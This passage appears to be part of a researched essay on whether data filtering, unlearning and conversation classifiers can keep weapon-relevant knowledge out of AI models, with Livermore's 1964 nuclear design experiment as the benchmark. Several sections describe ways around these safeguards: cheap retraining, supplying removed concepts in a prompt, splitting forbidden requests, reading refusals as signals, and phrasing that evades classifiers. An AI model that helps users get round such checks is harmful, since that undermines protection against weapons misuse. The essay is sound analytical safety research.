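All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, so it matters whether filtering still works as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in models trained on protein sequences instead of text.

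Larger filtered models can do better on the removed subject even as they fall further behind unfiltered ones. In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved about 36 percent as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones did, because they had learned something about viruses from the rest of the data. Their absolute ability was still rising, and it matters more in judging risk than how far they trail otherwise identical unfiltered models.

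After training on the missing viral sequences, the protein models also recovered nearly all of what they had lost. Larger models cost more to retrain, but even the largest, with 3 billion parameters, cost no more than about $80.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, and every filter misses some. Their best classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added more errors. They suggest testing models with more than 7 billion parameters. The models in Deep Ignorance had about 7 billion.

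The choice of test subject also limits the results. Medicine and biology contain many separate facts, and a model that was never trained on a fact will usually fail a question about it. Designing a weapon, or finishing any long project, depends more on asking the right questions and noticing one's own mistakes, as the Livermore physicists found. Quizzes don't measure these skills, and the filtered models were too weak for anyone to test them on a project. O'Brien and colleagues also used the questions in WMDP-Bio rather than take on the awkward task of deciding which knowledge counts as dangerous.

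One of these experiments included nuclear physics. Roland and colleagues trained a model of 800 million parameters with small extra modules, each of which took up most of what the model learned about one subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and the removal survived a modest amount of retraining better than unlearning did. With this method, a company can train one model and switch on different subjects for different customers, which takes about a fifth of the training that five filtered models would need.

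But they removed academic nuclear physics as a whole, which the Livermore physicists were free to study. A filter that removed only writing about weapon design would match Livermore's experiment more closely. Roland and colleagues did not try this, and it may be harder to do. According to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), filtering out an entire field of science has so far given more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic within one.

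## Whether models can derive what was removed

The closest counterpart to the Livermore physicists would be a capable model trained on all of physics but nothing about weapons, then given the task that Hudgins set in 1964. Running this experiment outside a government laboratory would create a legal problem, because a good answer would probably be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. Researchers therefore study derivation in harmless subjects. Some remove an ordinary fact from a model and test whether it can work the fact out again. Others train a model only on text from before a certain year and ask it about later discoveries.

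Whether a model can derive removed knowledge depends largely on what kind of knowledge it is. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, use a distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts from the computer scientists Kalai and Vempala. An arbitrary fact follows from no rule, so a model can only learn it by reading it. Their example is that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A systematic fact follows from rules, so a model that has learned the rules can get it right without having seen it, as when it compares two numbers that appear nowhere in its training text.

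Filtering protects arbitrary facts such as publication dates well, because a model can't derive them by reasoning, but it protects systematic facts only if the model reasons too poorly to derive them. Designing a weapon takes both kinds. The Livermore physicists looked up other people's measurements and calculated what followed from them. A filter aimed at weapons would leave most of the published measurements in place, because ordinary physics needs them.

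### Facts scattered over many documents

A model can also learn a fact that no single document contains. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements giving the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The model could then name the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. The researchers found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

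This is closer to assembling facts than deriving them, and it resembles the government's compilation argument against *The Progressive*. A filter that judges one document at a time would pass every one of those statements about distances. But the researchers supplied many accurate clues that all pointed to the same city, and public writing about weapons is much less consistent.

Unlearning has a similar weakness. If a model is made to forget that Anna is Ben's mother but still knows that Anna is Clara's mother and that Ben and Clara have the same parents, it can work out the forgotten fact in one step. *Breaking Chains* (2024) proposes a check for questions that depend on a forgotten fact. The check splits a question into simpler ones, has the original model answer them, and measures how uncertain the unlearned model is about those answers. High uncertainty suggests that the question depends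 on something the model was supposed to forget. A company can run this check on its own servers, where it can keep the original model for comparison. The method cannot protect a model that anyone may download, and it looks only for facts that somebody has already listed.

Tests of this weakness have been narrow. Most earlier benchmarks used multi-step questions that were simple chains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces one that covers several logical forms of multi-step question and adds deliberate attempts to recover the forgotten knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on WMDP, a quiz that has neither feature, according to the paper's comparison of existing benchmarks. The models' near-chance scores are good evidence that they could not recall the answers, but weaker evidence about what a better reasoner could have inferred from the biology that remained.

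### Models that stop at a certain year

A simple way to remove knowledge is to filter training text by publication date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They call such models "vintage", a term they take from the researcher Owain Evans, and hope to test whether one can arrive at inventions made after its cutoff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on everything up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

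So far the results are modest. Levine and colleagues showed their vintage models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing a hundred attempts at each problem. Nobody in 1930 had written about digital computers, so a correct program had to come from older knowledge and the examples in the prompt. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions. Performance improved slowly but steadily with the amount of training.

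A test in physics went no better. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*. He then gave the model descriptions of experimental results that classical physics could not explain, and the lift thought experiment that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it could not develop the thought. Most of its answers imitated the language of old physics books.

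These failures are weaker evidence than they look, because vintage models are poor at many things besides discovery. Most of their training text comes from scanned pages, and software misreads old print. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on text transcribed by people, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Their 1930 model also did worse than its modern twin on standard tests, even after they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. A cutoff date also removes decades of general science, whereas the Livermore physicists had all the unclassified physics published by 1964.

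Successes would also be hard to interpret, because later text can leak into a model's training data. The 1930 model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues explain that a modern book may be misdated, or an old one may have a modern introduction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by testing its model on 2,344 historical events from before and after its cutoff. A correct answer about a later event probably means that later text leaked in. The paper notes that the check works only if the model can recall earlier events, since a model that recalled no history would also appear free of leaks. Dobson and Selden's log of buildings, lectures and overheard remarks served the same purpose at Livermore, but they could record where they had been, while researchers have to infer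 a model's exposure from its answers.

Some researchers have proposed stricter tests. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Einstein Test* that a committee of experts choose a historical breakthrough and that the system receive only the knowledge available up to that point. They concede that preparing such a collection is "obviously nontrivial". *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests using artificial worlds instead of history, because nobody has written about their hidden laws and so no book can have leaked them. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues ran a similar test in July 2026. According to 张, they gave an AI model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws and hoped it would find the law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system.

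### Recognising an answer and working it out

A large modern model has usually read about any famous discovery, so it may give the right answer from memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) separates remembering from reasoning by hiding the names. It tested a 2025 OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on five episodes, three from the history of science and two constructed as controls. For each episode, the model had to pick which of two rival accounts, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, was the reinterpretation, the one that gave known results a new meaning. The researchers ran each episode twelve times with the real names, twelve times with every name replaced but the statistics left in, and twelve times with the names replaced and the statistics removed. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

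| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed controls | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names removed, the model did no better than guessing on four of the five episodes, where it was right in about 35 percent of the trials that kept the statistics. The exception was relativity. The researchers think the model still recognised that episode because one of its formulas is distinctive whatever the symbols are called.

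Memory of the history books may not explain the whole drop. Scores on the constructed controls fell from 83 to 25 percent, although presumably no book describes them, so the names must have helped in some other way. A model that has read widely can reason from the meanings of ordinary scientific words, and someone asking a filtered model for help would leave those words in the question. The experiment is good evidence that people can mistake recognition for reasoning, but it used a small model and probably understates what a model can do with a normally worded problem.

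In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues similarly disguise landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and ask models to rebuild the solution. The relativity result points to a weakness in this design. Removing the technical terms from a question does not remove the knowledge from the model, and the structure of the problem is sometimes enough for the model to recall it.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using results that are too recent for the model to have read. In *InquiTree* (2026), they gave AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, research problems from thirty papers published before or after each model's training cutoff. The agents did worse on the later papers. The researchers concluded that current models are powerful at finding and combining existing knowledge but cannot yet go beyond it on their own. However, they had to estimate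 some of the cutoff dates, and thirty papers is a small sample once it is split in two. The conclusion also dates from June 2026, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

### False answers along with true ones

Even a model that can derive new facts will produce false ones too. Uzunoglu and colleagues worked out a theory of how the two are related. They divide everything a model might state into statements it has seen in training, a small frontier of plausible candidates, and a vast remainder that is almost entirely false. Discoveries come from the frontier. If γ is the average probability that a frontier statement the model produces is true, then it makes

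γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every false statement on the frontier. At γ = 50 percent, each discovery comes with one falsehood, and at 10 percent it comes with nine.

The number of discoveries depends on how much the training text left out, which statisticians can estimate by counting the facts that appear only once. Suppose each of 1,000 documents contains one fact, and 200 of those facts appear in no other document. About a fifth of new documents from the same source would contain a fact that the sample lacks. Uzunoglu and colleagues call facts that appear once "monofacts" and write μ for their share, here 0.2. They prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that a model states a true frontier fact is at most about β × μ, where β is the highest probability that any frontier candidate is true. If β is 0.5, the limit is 10 percent. The full formula adds terms for the sample size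 and the model's calibration error (how far its probabilities are from the real ones).

They tested the theory on two tasks: proposing chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and proposing changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The answers had become public only after the models' cutoff, and only an exact match counted. Models trained on sets with more monofacts made more discoveries in both model families they tried. Monofacts from one science also helped with discoveries in the other if the training set included some data from the second science.

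That condition is mildly encouraging for anyone who filters training data, because it suggests that training on a variety of other subjects cannot fully make up for one the model has never seen. But both tasks were prediction problems in fields the models had trained on, and neither resembles calculating a consequence from known physical laws.

The ratio of true to false answers matters more in a long project. A materials laboratory can test ten formulas and keep the one that works, but a group that can't test them has to know which one to believe. The Livermore designers had the same problem with their predicted yield.

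### The argument that reasoning defeats removal

Some researchers think no removal method can solve the problem, because a useful model must keep general science and the ability to reason about it. If the dangerous subject follows from that science, a model that reasons well enough can rebuild it. Developers could prevent this only by removing the science or weakening the reasoning, which would take away the abilities people wanted the model for.

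*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Suppose a model knows what ears, eyes and tails are, and what "big", "striped" and "gallops" mean. It defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. To stop the model from reasoning about tigers, the developer removes that concept perfectly. The model still has every part of the definition, because it needs them for cats and zebras. If a user puts "a big, striped cat" in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again.

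Shumailov and colleagues call a model's recovery of removed knowledge "ununlearning." Better unlearning methods would not prevent it, because their example already assumes ideal removal, in which the model behaves as if it had never read about tigers. They also note that nobody can easily predict what a model could infer from a set of harmless facts, so a developer cannot list everything that would have to be removed.

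However, the example depends on a user who already knows what a tiger is and gives the model that knowledge, while the Livermore physicists had to find out most of what they needed. The model also needs only two steps to get from its retained facts to a tiger, while the physicists needed three person-years to get from theirs to a design. Shumailov and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how many steps a real model can manage.

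Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. A fact may come from a particular set of training documents, but an ability draws on many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, and harmless pieces can combine into a harmful ability. They consider unlearning most promising for privacy, where the task is to remove specific data about a person. They also warn that a model without knowledge of a danger may fail to recognise it. Rathi and Radford's results are some evidence against this worry, since their filtered models still learned to refuse medical questions, though they could not make finer distinctions within medicine.

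*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) takes a very different view of reasoning. Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from given premises, from abduction, which invents a new explanation. He thinks a modern model could plausibly have proved the theorems of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that it is structurally incapable of finding those assumptions, because they could not be found by spotting patterns in the little data Einstein had. If he is right, removing knowledge is safest when nothing in the remaining text implies the missing idea.

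This kind of protection suits nuclear weapons poorly. The great leap was knowing that a bomb is possible, which has been public since Hiroshima, and encyclopedias cover the general principles. A user could supply them in a sentence, as the user does with the tiger in Shumailov's example. The remaining work is closer to deduction and calculation, which even Zahavy accepts that models can do, but it also requires the judgment to tell a good answer from a bad one.

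Removal can be justified even if reconstruction is possible, because filtering makes an attacker spend more time, money or expertise, and a group may lack any of them. Even if a model could rebuild the subject, the user would have to know what to ask, check the answers and start again after mistakes, while an unfiltered model might just give the answer. Dennis called missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" in national weapons programmes, and missing text may have the same effect. Stephen Casper co-wrote both *Deep Ignorance* and the paper by Barez and colleagues, so a researcher can evidently recommend filtering and still doubt that removal is enough.

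Shumailov and colleagues also want developers to check questions and answers while people use the model. They expect this to be imperfect, partly because a user can split a forbidden request into harmless pieces. They add that if a model refuses to give one recipe out of several, the user can learn which one is worth pursuing. The Department of Energy similarly showed outsiders that Morland's article was worth pursuing when it sued to stop publication.

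The two camps disagree mainly about how much of the removed knowledge models will be able to derive by ordinary reasoning, and how soon. A filter protects against everyone except experts if the model needs an expert's help to derive the missing subject from the remaining science, but it protects very little if the model can do this alone. The outcome depends on how good models become at long derivations, and they have improved quickly.

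### How strong derivation has become

Mathematics shows derivation most clearly, because a correct answer follows from known rules and experts can check it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems mathematicians wrote to test models. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

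Open problems, whose answers nobody knows, are harder. In another test from Epoch's 2026 results, AI systems working within a fixed budget solved two of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or about 3 percent. They might have solved more with a larger budget, and Erdős's problems range from neglected puzzles to questions that experts have failed to answer for decades.

Some individual successes are more impressive than that rate suggests. According to 张, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May 2026. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the system introduced small new abstractions instead of only searching, though it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Uzunoglu and colleagues also mention AI contributions to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a construction concerning the equations of fluid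 flow. These results make Zahavy's claim that models cannot make a leap harder to defend, unless a leap means something as large as general relativity.

Rebuilding a removed subject is like a FrontierMath problem in that the solver knows a solution exists. But nobody provides a precise question with one checkable answer, which makes it more like an open problem. The Livermore physicists faced this difficulty too.

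### Six thousand hours

By a rough calculation, that work is far from what researchers have measured. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours.

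A person-year is about 2,000 working hours, so the three person-years at Livermore come to about 6,000 hours. Then

6,000 / 16 = 375,

and since 2⁸ is 256 and 2⁹ is 512, the horizon would have to double between eight and nine times to reach the length of the Livermore project. If each doubling took four months, this would take almost three years. At seven months per doubling, it would take five.

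These dates are not a forecast, because the two measures differ in ways that could make the dates too early or too late. The figure of 375 is too high in one respect, because METR counts the hours of a skilled person, while the Livermore physicists were beginners who spent much of their time learning the subject. Frank thought that almost half of their effort had gone into documentation. An experienced designer might have needed only a fraction of the 6,000 hours, and a model that already knows the physics and writes quickly might skip much of the learning and paperwork.

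In other ways the task was harder than its hours suggest. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a result that can be scored, while nobody at Livermore had defined success. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, which is too often for something that has to work. The total also leaves out the laboratory's own work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so extending them to 6,000 hours is guesswork. The model it tested had also been trained on a wide range of text about software, whereas a filtered model would have had no training on its subject.

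A long project can be split into short tasks, but its chance of success then depends on whether anyone can tell which tasks failed. Suppose the 6,000 hours were divided into 375 tasks of 16 hours, and a model had an even chance of succeeding at each. If nobody could detect failures, the project would succeed only if the model got all 375 tasks right the first time. The chance of that is 1 in 2³⁷⁵, which is effectively zero. If a perfect check caught every failure, the model could retry each task until it succeeded, which would take about two attempts per task, or 750 in all.

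Any real project would fall between these extremes, depending on how well someone can check the pieces. In mathematics and programming, checking is often easy, which may be one reason models have improved so fast there. The Livermore physicists had little criticism to check their work against, and the novices in the biology trial could not spot the models' errors.

### Watching for nuclear conversations

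Companies that run models on their own servers can also look at what people ask. In 2025 Anthropic described a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the company built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The agency supplied a list of warning signs and checked whether the classifier had judged test questions correctly. To protect users' privacy, the developers tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations. The classifier was right 96 percent of the time. Anthropic said it was already using the tool on its Claude models and that other companies could easily adopt it.

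The figure is hard to apply to real use because it combines two kinds of error, missing a concerning conversation and flagging a harmless one. FedScoop mentions that false alarms could happen. Concerning conversations must be extremely rare, so even a small rate of false alarms would matter. If 150 of the test prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics would produce 20,000 false alarms, and human reviewers would have to find the few real cases among them. Real users also phrase things in ways that test writers don't expect, and someone with bad intentions may avoid the words on any list.

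The classifier is suited to the weakness that Shumailov and colleagues described, since it covers what users bring into a conversation as well as what the model already knows. Like refusals, it cannot protect a model that people run on their own computers.

Published results on what models can contribute to weapon design are lacking. Anthropic had earlier announced a partnership with the agency for red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous answers out of a model, but no one has published a nuclear equivalent of the biology trial, with numbers and a comparison group. This is unsurprising given the rules on Restricted Data, and officials would have reason to withhold even a reassuring result because it could show outsiders where the models go wrong. As with the cuts in the Livermore reports, the lack of published results is not evidence either way.
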